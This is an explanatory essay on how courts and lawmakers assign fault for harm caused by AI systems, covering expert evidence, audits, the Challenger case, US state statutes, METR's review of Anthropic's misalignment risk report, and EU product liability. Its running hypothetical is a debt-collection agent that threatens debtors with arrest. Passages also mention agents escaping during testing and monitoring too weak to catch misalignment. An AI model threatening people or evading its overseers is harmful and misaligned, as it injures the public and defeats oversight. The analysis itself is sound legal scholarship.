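In American federal courts, the judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the judge may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other researchers have reviewed it, its known error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Courts in some states, including New York, mainly consider whether the field generally accepts the method.

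A simple behavioural test should pass without much trouble. An expert who ran the agent 10,000 times and counted 50 threats can explain exactly what she did, and the other side can repeat the test. A probe with a measured error rate on similar conversations might also pass.

A detailed account of the mechanism is easier to challenge. Barez and colleagues say that the field has no widely accepted standards for evaluating its methods, and that several explanations can fit the same observations. They describe small networks trained on a type of algebra problem. In 2023, one group explained how the networks worked. In 2024, a second group argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third then showed that both were incomplete. This is how science should work, but a judge might have hesitated to let a jury rely on the 2023 explanation at a trial that year.

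Disagreement among experts doesn't by itself make evidence inadmissible, since juries often hear conflicting experts. Admissibility also depends on what the evidence is offered to prove. If the claimant offers an old audit report only to show that the manager had received a warning, she doesn't have to prove that the tool was right. The report could therefore be admissible to show notice even if it is inadmissible to show cause.

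### A clean audit as a defence

If failing to audit can count against a developer, a clean audit will count in its favour. Unreliable tools might then do more to protect defendants from liability than to protect the public from harm.

Developers already argue along these lines about ordinary testing. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; they say they took reasonable precautions. In its answer in the *Raine* case, OpenAI describes "state-of-the-art testing" related to users' mental health and says GPT-4o passed. Krook expects that once an industry standard exists, following it would help developers deny that they were reckless.

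An impressive scan of a model's internals could persuade jurors even more than a test score, because few of them could question it. But on the figures used above, a clean result would reduce the chance of a fault only from 40% to 25%. If the firm treated that result as proof of safety and stopped reading complaints, debtors could end up worse off than with no audit. Barez and colleagues also warn that these tools can fail silently when a model receives unfamiliar inputs, so nobody may notice that the clean result no longer applies.

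The defence is strongest against accusations of deliberate harm. If a manager honestly believed a clean report, she wasn't aware of a substantial risk, so she wasn't reckless, even if she was foolish to believe it. In a negligence case, the jury can ask whether a reasonable manager would have relied on that report. A 40% miss rate would be a good reason to say no, or at least to expect other checks.

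Audits can still be useful despite this worry, but it is a reason to look closely at what they covered. Barez and colleagues recommend that a report describe exactly what the auditors searched rather than claim that the model contains no deception. Rane would presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable and let developers rebut this by publishing full analyses, or by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative range of real uses. Under that approach, the debt-collection firm would get little credit for a private scan that nobody could check, and more for letting outside testers pose as confused callers to its agent.

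## How organisations review their own conduct

Outside testers can show how the agent treats confused callers, but not what anyone at the firm was thinking when they released it. The firm's managers are usually the first to look into that, because they have to decide whom to discipline and what to change long before a jury hears the case. Airlines and hospitals have done this for decades, and many use an approach called "just culture".

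Staff soon stop reporting mistakes if their airline punishes every one, but an airline that punishes nothing ends up tolerating dangerous conduct. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents takes a middle position called just culture, which doesn't punish staff for conduct in keeping with their experience and training but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

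David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, popularised a scheme with three categories:

| Category | What the person did | Usual response | Nearest level of fault in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Made a slip or an honest mistake | Console her and fix the system | None, or negligence |
| At-risk behaviour | Took a shortcut without seeing the risk, or believing it was justified | Coach her and remove the reason for the shortcut | Negligence, sometimes recklessness |
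| Reckless behaviour | Saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk and took it | Discipline her | Recklessness |

The match with the law is only approximate. A nurse who picks up the wrong one of two nearly identical vials may get sympathy from her hospital while the hospital pays damages for her negligence.

### Would a colleague have done the same?

The British psychologist James Reason set out a series of questions for sorting these cases in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Did the person intend the harm? Had she been drinking or taking drugs? Did she knowingly break a rule, and could people actually follow that rule? If those questions don't give an answer, Reason applies a substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston. He asks whether an equally competent and well-motivated colleague could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, punishing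 her achieves little, because the next person in the job would probably make the same error.

Suppose the debt-collection firm's testers had a form for recording wrong balances and rude language. They noted the two threats under "other" and moved on. The firm could run the substitution test as an experiment, giving the same form, deadline and transcripts to ten testers from another team without mentioning the heart attack. If eight of them also moved on, the main fault is probably in the form, which gave testers no way to raise an alarm. (Ten is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 97%.)

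The engineers look more like a case of risky habit. Suppose earlier agents that they rewarded only for money had caused no trouble, and adding a penalty for abusive messages would have taken two weeks. The engineers' colleagues would very likely have left the penalty out too. But the test measures what is normal, and a normal practice can still be careless, as the tugs without radios showed. The engineers may deserve coaching instead of dismissal, while the firm is still liable for negligence.

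Reason's test works worst for the executive who approved the release. If she saw only a one-page summary with the words "testing complete", most executives would have signed too, and her approval looks like an error. But suppose she read about the threats and released the agent anyway because the quarter was ending. Most executives with the same bonus might have done the same, but it would be odd to excuse her for that, since she set the deadline and could have moved it. The test suits pilots, mechanics and nurses, who work under conditions that other people control. For an executive, it seems better to ask directly what she knew and why she went ahead.

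She may also appoint the people who conduct the review. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that who draws the line between honest error and misconduct matters more than where they draw it.

### How a known fault becomes routine

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes eroded the seals.

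The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, although their conduct looked reckless and many people had concluded that they broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Each time the engineers saw damage, they analysed it, decided that the remaining margin was acceptable and recorded their reasons. The shuttle then flew and came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

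The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting because of the cold. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The engineers' case looked weak partly because they had compared only launches with damaged seals, which had happened in both cool and warm weather. Thiokol and NASA also had the figures for launches without damage, but nobody put the two sets together that night. Combined, they show that seals were damaged in all four launches at 63°F or below, compared with three of the roughly 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage in all four of the coldest launches would be less than 1 in 200.

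A developer can get into the same position with a model's known faults. Suppose the first version of the debt-collection agent makes a threat in 1 conversation out of 2,000, and the firm accepts this after a proper review. The rate rises to 1 in 700 in the second version and 1 in 200 in the third. Each new version makes threats about three times as often as the one before, but reviewers compare it only with that one. An outsider who reads the file afterwards will see that the firm knew about the threats before each of the three releases. That looks like deliberate wrongdoing, but the reviewers may have sincerely believed they were approving a small change to an acceptable product.

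Vaughan's account gives good reason not to infer purpose from such a file. It is a weaker defence to recklessness because, on the usual reading of the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a substantial risk isn't excused just by believing it justified. The firm's position also differs from NASA's before *Challenger*. Every shuttle before 1986 had come back, which gave NASA real but misleading evidence that the damage was tolerable. The debt-collection firm has no such evidence about the threats, because each one is itself a harm and about 1,000 people receive one every month. Even if normalisation could explain why nobody expected a heart attack, it can hardly explain why nobody thought the threats wronged debtors.

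Not everyone at Thiokol came to see the damage as normal. Six months before the accident, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". A manager who has read such a memo will find it harder to say later that the danger had come to look routine.

### What to write down

An outsider can tell these situations apart only if somebody kept the right records at the time. For the debt-collection firm, a useful entry might contain:

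- **Test result:** 3 March, version 3, 400 transcripts, 2 threats of arrest.
- **Who saw it:** the head of collections, on 4 March.
- **Decision and reasons:** release on 6 March, because a new filter blocks threats and a retest of 400 transcripts found none.
- **Dissent:** one tester wanted a retest of 2,000.
- **Action after reports:** on 2 April, after ten complaints, staff searched all transcripts for "arrest".

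This entry suggests carelessness at worst. The head of collections had a reason to think the problem was fixed, though not a very good one, since a useless filter would still have had a 13% chance of passing the retest. The dissenting tester's objection was reasonable, and a jury might well call the release negligent.

If the recorded reason were "quarter closes on Friday", the same entry would point to recklessness. Without the line about who saw the result, an outsider couldn't tell whether the head of collections ignored the threats or never heard of them. A blank last line would suggest that nobody acted on the complaints.

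The firm should write its reasons down before anyone knows how the release turns out, because people remember their doubts differently after an accident. It should also set a limit in advance, such as 1 threat in 1,000 conversations, and require a written reason for changing it. This wouldn't prevent normalisation but would make it visible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly has a section on what the company has changed since the previous report, including its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Readers can then ask whether the company changed a threshold because of new evidence or for convenience.

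### What California and New York require

Most firms can decide for themselves how much of this to record. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, limits that choice for developers of the most powerful models. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), they must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

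The framework is probably the most useful of these documents for judging fault. The California Legislature requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" it. A developer that publishes a precaution and then skips it can't easily claim that nobody thought the precaution necessary. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. It describes the statute as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering the government to check what they say.

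Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted originals for five years, so that a later investigator can ask for them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to California's statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can seek them, so an injured person can't sue over a missing report but could use a published one as evidence of negligence.

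Neither statute requires a developer to record which manager read a test result or who objected to a release. California's whistleblower protection partly fills that gap. It bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their officers and directors on its reports at least quarterly, so a director who has attended such a briefing can't plausibly claim that only the engineers knew of the warning. New York's final version has no whistleblower protection and doesn't require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

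The *Challenger* case shows why dissenters need protection. Allan McDonald, who managed Thiokol's booster project, refused to sign the launch approval and later told the presidential commission about the engineers' objections. The company demoted him and reversed the demotion only under pressure from Congress.

A House discussion draft would replace these state rules with federal versions that carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

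### Candour and the claimant's lawyers

An honest review also helps anyone who sues the firm. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A memo with the line "we should have caught this in March" helps the firm improve, but a claimant's lawyer can read it to the jury. This gives firms another reason not to investigate.

Organisations usually protect such a memo by having lawyers run the review. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a separate rule gives some protection to documents prepared for expected litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company could withhold what its employees had told its lawyers, but that the government could still question those employees about what had happened. So the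 debt-collection firm may be able to withhold its lawyers' account of the release meeting, but not the two transcripts, even if it copies a lawyer into every email.

Courts also check why a firm commissioned a report. After a 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One had its lawyers oversee an outside investigation. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned much the same one anyway for business reasons.

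Legal privilege can weaken the review itself. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who handle cyberattacks and found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. This protects the firm's secrets, but the firm learns less from the attack. Outsiders also lose evidence, because the withheld documents are often the ones that would distinguish an honest mistake from a reckless decision.

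Aviation handles this better by separating safety investigation from the assignment of blame. Under US federal law, claimants in a damages suit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the cause of a crash, though they can generally use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI incidents could protect a firm's analysis of what went wrong while leaving test results, dates and decisions open to discovery. That seems fair, because a claimant trying to establish whether a manager was reckless mainly needs to know what the manager had read before the release, not what the firm concluded afterwards.

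### An outsider's verdict

Some developers now let outsiders judge their reasoning before anything has gone wrong. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, its models pursuing aims the company didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in the risk.

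The reviewers asked whether the conclusion was right and, separately, whether the evidence supported it. Both questions also matter in court. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is careless even if he is right that the road is clear. In May, METR (2026) had taken a similar view of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the staff survey was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

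Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions. Some examples left out of the public report made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers with only the public version would probably have judged the company too favourably.

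Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, and that some evidence must stay private because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The new arrangement lets outside evaluators see more evidence, but won't necessarily make more of it public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR was free to disclose the redactions.

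Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A court should therefore treat a review like METR's as informed opinion about whether the evidence was good enough, not as proof that any model was dangerous.

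The October review, like an internal audit report, is useful as evidence of notice, meaning that an organisation had been told of a problem. Anthropic gave feedback on the review before METR published it, so somebody at the company had read the criticism by then. If one of Anthropic's models later caused harm in a way that better monitoring would have caught, a claimant could ask what the company changed after reading the review.

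## Rules that need no proof of a state of mind

Records and reviews help establish what people at a firm knew, but lawmakers can also write rules that depend less on this knowledge. They can make firms pay for harm however careful they were, presume facts that claimants struggle to prove, ban particular defences, or make it a crime to create a risk. These rules make it easier to hold a firm responsible, but they blur the difference between deliberate harm, carelessness and bad luck.

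### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, the woman who had the heart attack would have to prove that the agent's threat caused it, but not that anyone at the debt-collection firm had been careless. An old argument for this rule is that whoever profits from a danger should pay for the harm it causes. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which Ramakrishnan cites, sparks from a traction engine burned a haystack, and an English court made the engine's owner pay without proof of negligence. The court reasoned that the owner of a profitable machine can afford to pay for the damage, and that the public is better off without a machine that can't cover its own costs.

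Another argument for these rules is that injured people have trouble getting evidence. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of California's highest court wrote that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does, a point that is at least as true when the product is a trained model.

Economists add that strict liability affects whether a firm uses a dangerous technology at all. In the earlier example, the debt-collection agent causes $600,000 of serious injuries a year, and a $200,000 review would halve them. Suppose the agent earns the firm $400,000 a year more than sending letters would. Under negligence, the firm pays for the review, owes nothing for the remaining injuries, and is still $200,000 better off than with letters. Under strict liability, it also owes $300,000 for those injuries,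 which leaves it $100,000 worse off, so it goes back to letters.

American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Ramakrishnan doubts that the doctrine fits AI developers, because courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them. The third Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and models with dangerous abilities may soon be common. A legislature could override both limits, but it would have to decide which abilities count. The ability to attack a power grid without human help probably should count, but the ability to find flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, is a less clear case. Ramakrishnan thinks the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh the risk against the reasons for taking it, which negligence law already does.

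### Misuse and benefits to the public

Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general rule of strict liability is that developers would pay for too much. If a model helps people send email efficiently, somebody will use it to spread malware. If a developer gives a university a copy of its model to adapt for diagnosing rare diseases, the university may do so carelessly and a patient may suffer. He thinks hardly any court would make the developer pay in either case. A general-purpose model also has such varied uses that its developer would struggle to insure against them.

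The developer also receives only a small part of its model's benefit. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $2 to the person who asked but earns the developer one cent. One user takes an overdose with the help of an answer, at a cost of $500,000. The public gains $1.5 million overall, but under strict liability the developer earns $10,000 and owes $500,000, so it would be better off refusing to answer.

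Gabriel Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would deal with this by combining strict liability with subsidies for beneficial activities. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would lose money on the dosage questions, and so would still have its model refuse them. Only a subsidy for answering those questions would help, and governments are unlikely to manage one that detailed.

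This argument is persuasive for the developer of a general-purpose model but much less so for the debt-collection firm. The firm chose the agent's only task and keeps the revenue, no outsider misused the agent, and the threats don't benefit the public. Ramakrishnan himself is open to a narrow form of strict liability for plainly flawed behaviour, which would work much like his malfunction rule.

### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

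A firm can't pay more than it has, so liability gives it less incentive to avoid damage that exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer, worth less than a trillion dollars, that can release a model in two ways. The first carries a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The second is more profitable and carries a 1% risk of causing five trillion. Choosing the second adds $40 billion to the expected damage, but under strict liability the developer has a 1% chance of losing everything in both cases, so it picks the more profitable one.

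Under a negligence rule, the first, safer plan gives the developer a better chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. Suppose the developer is worth $800 billion, and the safer plan would halve its chance of being found liable after a disaster, cutting its expected loss from $8 billion to $4 billion. The developer would then choose the safer plan unless the other plan would earn at least $4 billion more.

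A second example of his, however, shows that negligence has a similar weakness. A developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected damage to the public | Developer's cost plus expected liability, if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
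| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Negligence leads to a safer choice if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected damage. If the court holds the developer to that standard, avoiding liability would cost $200 million, so the developer chooses the basic programme and risks being held liable.

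On Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence liability doesn't give this developer enough financial reason to adopt the comprehensive programme, though he says it gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes. The developer's expected loss is at most $100 million even if it does nothing, so the threat of compensation can't justify spending $200 million. A regulator could require the programme. The example therefore supports his broader conclusion that liability needs regulation alongside it more than it supports choosing negligence over strict liability.

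### Europe's presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability and makes proof easier for claimants. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A claimant doesn't have to prove fault but must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the law requires or that people may reasonably expect.

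The debt-collection firm would count as a manufacturer even though it built the agent for its own use. So would a company that sold somebody else's agent under its own brand. But the directive covers harm to people and not lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The woman who had a heart attack could claim, and so could a debtor with a medically recognised psychological injury, but not a debtor who only paid money she didn't owe.

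If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The directive also contains several presumptions, all of which the firm may rebut:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The firm failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
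| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever of these is likely |

The last row seems written for opaque learned systems. As EUbusiness explains, a court may then require the claimant to prove only that a defect, or its causal role, was likely. How much this helps the claimant depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so the lower standard is a real help there. In Ireland, claimants in civil cases already win on the balance of probabilities, so it may add little.

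A threat of arrest would probably count as an obvious malfunction, so the debtor might not need the firm's documents to prove a defect. The disclosure rule matters more for subtle faults, such as a system that presses confused debtors harder. However, a firm can't disclose the results of a test it never ran, so firms keep some of their old incentive not to look for faults.

The EU's Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in 2015, when it ruled that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could be defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty (Chambers, *Defective by design*). That reasoning suits trained models, because a claimant can often count a model's failures without being able to explain them.

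### Defects that nobody could discover

The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so the debt-collection firm can't rely on its own staff's ignorance of the threats, which anyone could have found by reading transcripts.

A developer whose model showed emergent misalignment in 2024 would have had a better argument that the defect was undiscoverable. But the manufacturer has to show that this remained true for as long as the product was under its control. A developer that keeps updating its model therefore can't rely only on what scientists knew at release. Better interpretability tools would narrow the defence further.

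The defence brings back some of the dispute about foreseeability, but in a form that favours claimants. It fails if the fault was discoverable at all, even if only by a test too expensive for a reasonable firm to run. Member states may also exclude the defence in some circumstances.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and at least one will probably be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet introduced its bill in parliament five days before the deadline. A directive binds governments and doesn't by itself give people rights against private firms. An Austrian debtor would therefore have to rely on the old law for now, although judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

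### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Claims for purely financial loss or discrimination still depend on each country's own rules, as do most claims against a firm that only uses an agent. Claims for harm caused by an agent that escapes during testing may also depend on those rules, because a manufacturer isn't liable under the product rules if it never put the product on the market or into service.

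*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing. The parliamentary groups that usually support the Commission's president disagree about this legislation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

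American courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product. The judge in the Garcia case treated Character.AI's chatbot as one in 2025, but a California judge refused in 2023 to treat social media platforms as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes a bill that would classify AI systems as products. That would help many claimants, but American courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to a negligence test.

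### Closing one defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, changes much less. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute still allows the debt-collection firm to argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the threats, that the debtor's heart attack had another cause, or that somebody else was partly to blame. If the claim requires intent, the firm can also deny that anyone had it.

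The banned argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. To show that the threats were unforeseeable, the firm would probably explain that the agent learned them in training without instructions from anyone. That is nearly the argument the statute bans, but the firm would be using it to show what people could have expected. A judge could allow it for that purpose and tell the jury that the agent's autonomy doesn't excuse the firm, so banning the other use of it sacrifices very little.

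### Making the risk itself a crime

Criminal law can avoid some disputes about harm by punishing the creation of a danger. The *Model Penal Code* makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A prosecutor could charge the manager who read the two transcripts before anyone had a heart attack. The prosecutor would still have to prove that she was aware of a substantial risk of serious injury, which is harder than proving that she knew about the threats.

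Gervais and Nay's proposed offence of creating unjustifiable risks by deploying AI could work in the same way. The inquiry would focus on the day the system was released rather than the day of the injury, but legislators would still have to decide what the person releasing it must have known to be guilty.

Britain already has an offence that requires no guilty mind. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect the public from health and safety risks that their business creates, so far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction because its poorly maintained cooling system might have spread legionella bacteria. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone had breathed them in. The employer must prove that it did what was reasonably practicable, so the offence resembles negligence with the burden of proof reversed.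 Courts have not tested whether the offence covers frightening phone calls from an AI agent.

### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. The proposal would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's activity in the state. Legislators won't consider a bill before March 2027 unless there is a special session (Reynolds, 2026, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*).

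Uthmeier's office didn't publish a full bill, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that it didn't specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. Read literally, the summary requires no proof of either. An earlier Florida bill on companion chatbots, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482*, specified liability for "knowing or reckless violations".

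The law's effect would depend heavily on this missing detail. If prosecutors had to prove that an employee knew the chatbot was helping a particular criminal, they would almost never succeed, because employees don't read most conversations. If recklessness were enough, they could convict a company that knew its safeguards often missed people planning violence and did nothing about it.

If no state of mind were required, even excellent safeguards wouldn't protect a company from conviction. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask a chatbot for help with a crime and it refuses 99.9% of them. If the other ten go on to commit their crimes, the company would be guilty ten times a day. The penalties would work like a tax on running a chatbot, and a conviction would be little evidence of how the company had behaved.

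Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said, when he opened his criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). His comparison leaves out state of mind. A librarian who tells a stranger when the student union is busiest isn't an accomplice to a shooting unless she intends to help him commit it. A law that didn't require this intent would treat the company more harshly than existing law treats the person in Uthmeier's comparison.

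### Punishment without a guilty mind

The usual objection to such laws is that a conviction condemns people as well as costing them money, and it is unjust to condemn someone who did nothing blameworthy. Stephanie Sweet rented out rooms in a farmhouse and visited only occasionally. Her tenants smoked cannabis there without her knowledge, and magistrates convicted her of being concerned in managing premises used for smoking cannabis. The House of Lords quashed the conviction in *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), holding that courts should presume that Parliament intends a serious offence to require a guilty mind.

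Courts have accepted some offences that require no proof of a state of mind, mostly under rules that protect public health and safety. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. The prosecution didn't have to prove that he intended or knew of the violation, and he was fined $250. The *Model Penal Code* also keeps penalties low for offences without a fault requirement. It generally reduces them to "violations", which aren't crimes and can't lead to prison.

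The objection is weaker when the defendant is a company, which can't go to prison or feel ashamed. But a civil penalty would be enough if the purpose is only to make the company pay. The stronger sanctions in Florida's proposal, such as suspending a company's business, are easier to justify against a company that knew its safeguards were failing. A compromise would let the company avoid conviction by proving it took reasonable precautions, as the British safety offence does.

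### A shield for end users

These proposals mostly make it easier to hold companies responsible, but Pearson's proposal in *Whodunit?* would make it harder to hold users responsible. If an AI system commits a tort or a crime while someone is using it, the claimant or prosecutor would have to prove that the user was at least reckless, which Pearson defines as having thought of the possibility and ignored it. Liability for merely negligent use would fall on the developer, or on the company that marketed the system, if different.

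Pearson's example is an elderly blogger who uses AI to gather news and unknowingly publishes a scandal the AI made up. Developers can see which mistakes recur among their users and filter them out, whereas the blogger could protect herself only by avoiding many harmless uses of AI. He would remove the protection from users who have technical expertise, have already seen the same model do something similar, or deliberately chose a model obviously designed to be dangerous.

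As support, he cites a 2024 case in which a lawyer filed citations to cases that Google Bard had invented. The judge called this negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but didn't sanction him. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the lawyer believed that a colleague had found the cases, and the sanctions at issue required bad faith whether or not anyone had used AI.

The shield makes sense for the blogger but could be dangerous if companies counted as end users. A collection agency using a rented agent could release it without testing and say that no one had thought it might make threats. Pearson's exception for previous experience would remove the agency's protection once complaints arrived, but debtors threatened before then would have no negligence claim against it. Limiting the shield to consumers would avoid this.

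Pearson also suggests that developers could require every new user to take a tutorial on the system's dangers, which would give users enough knowledge to lose the shield. If so, a developer could shift liability back to the blogger with a short tutorial. He also doesn't say whether a developer must have been careless to be liable for a user's negligence. If not, his proposal would protect users by imposing a form of strict liability on developers, with the same problems of insurance and lost public benefits that Ramakrishnan describes.
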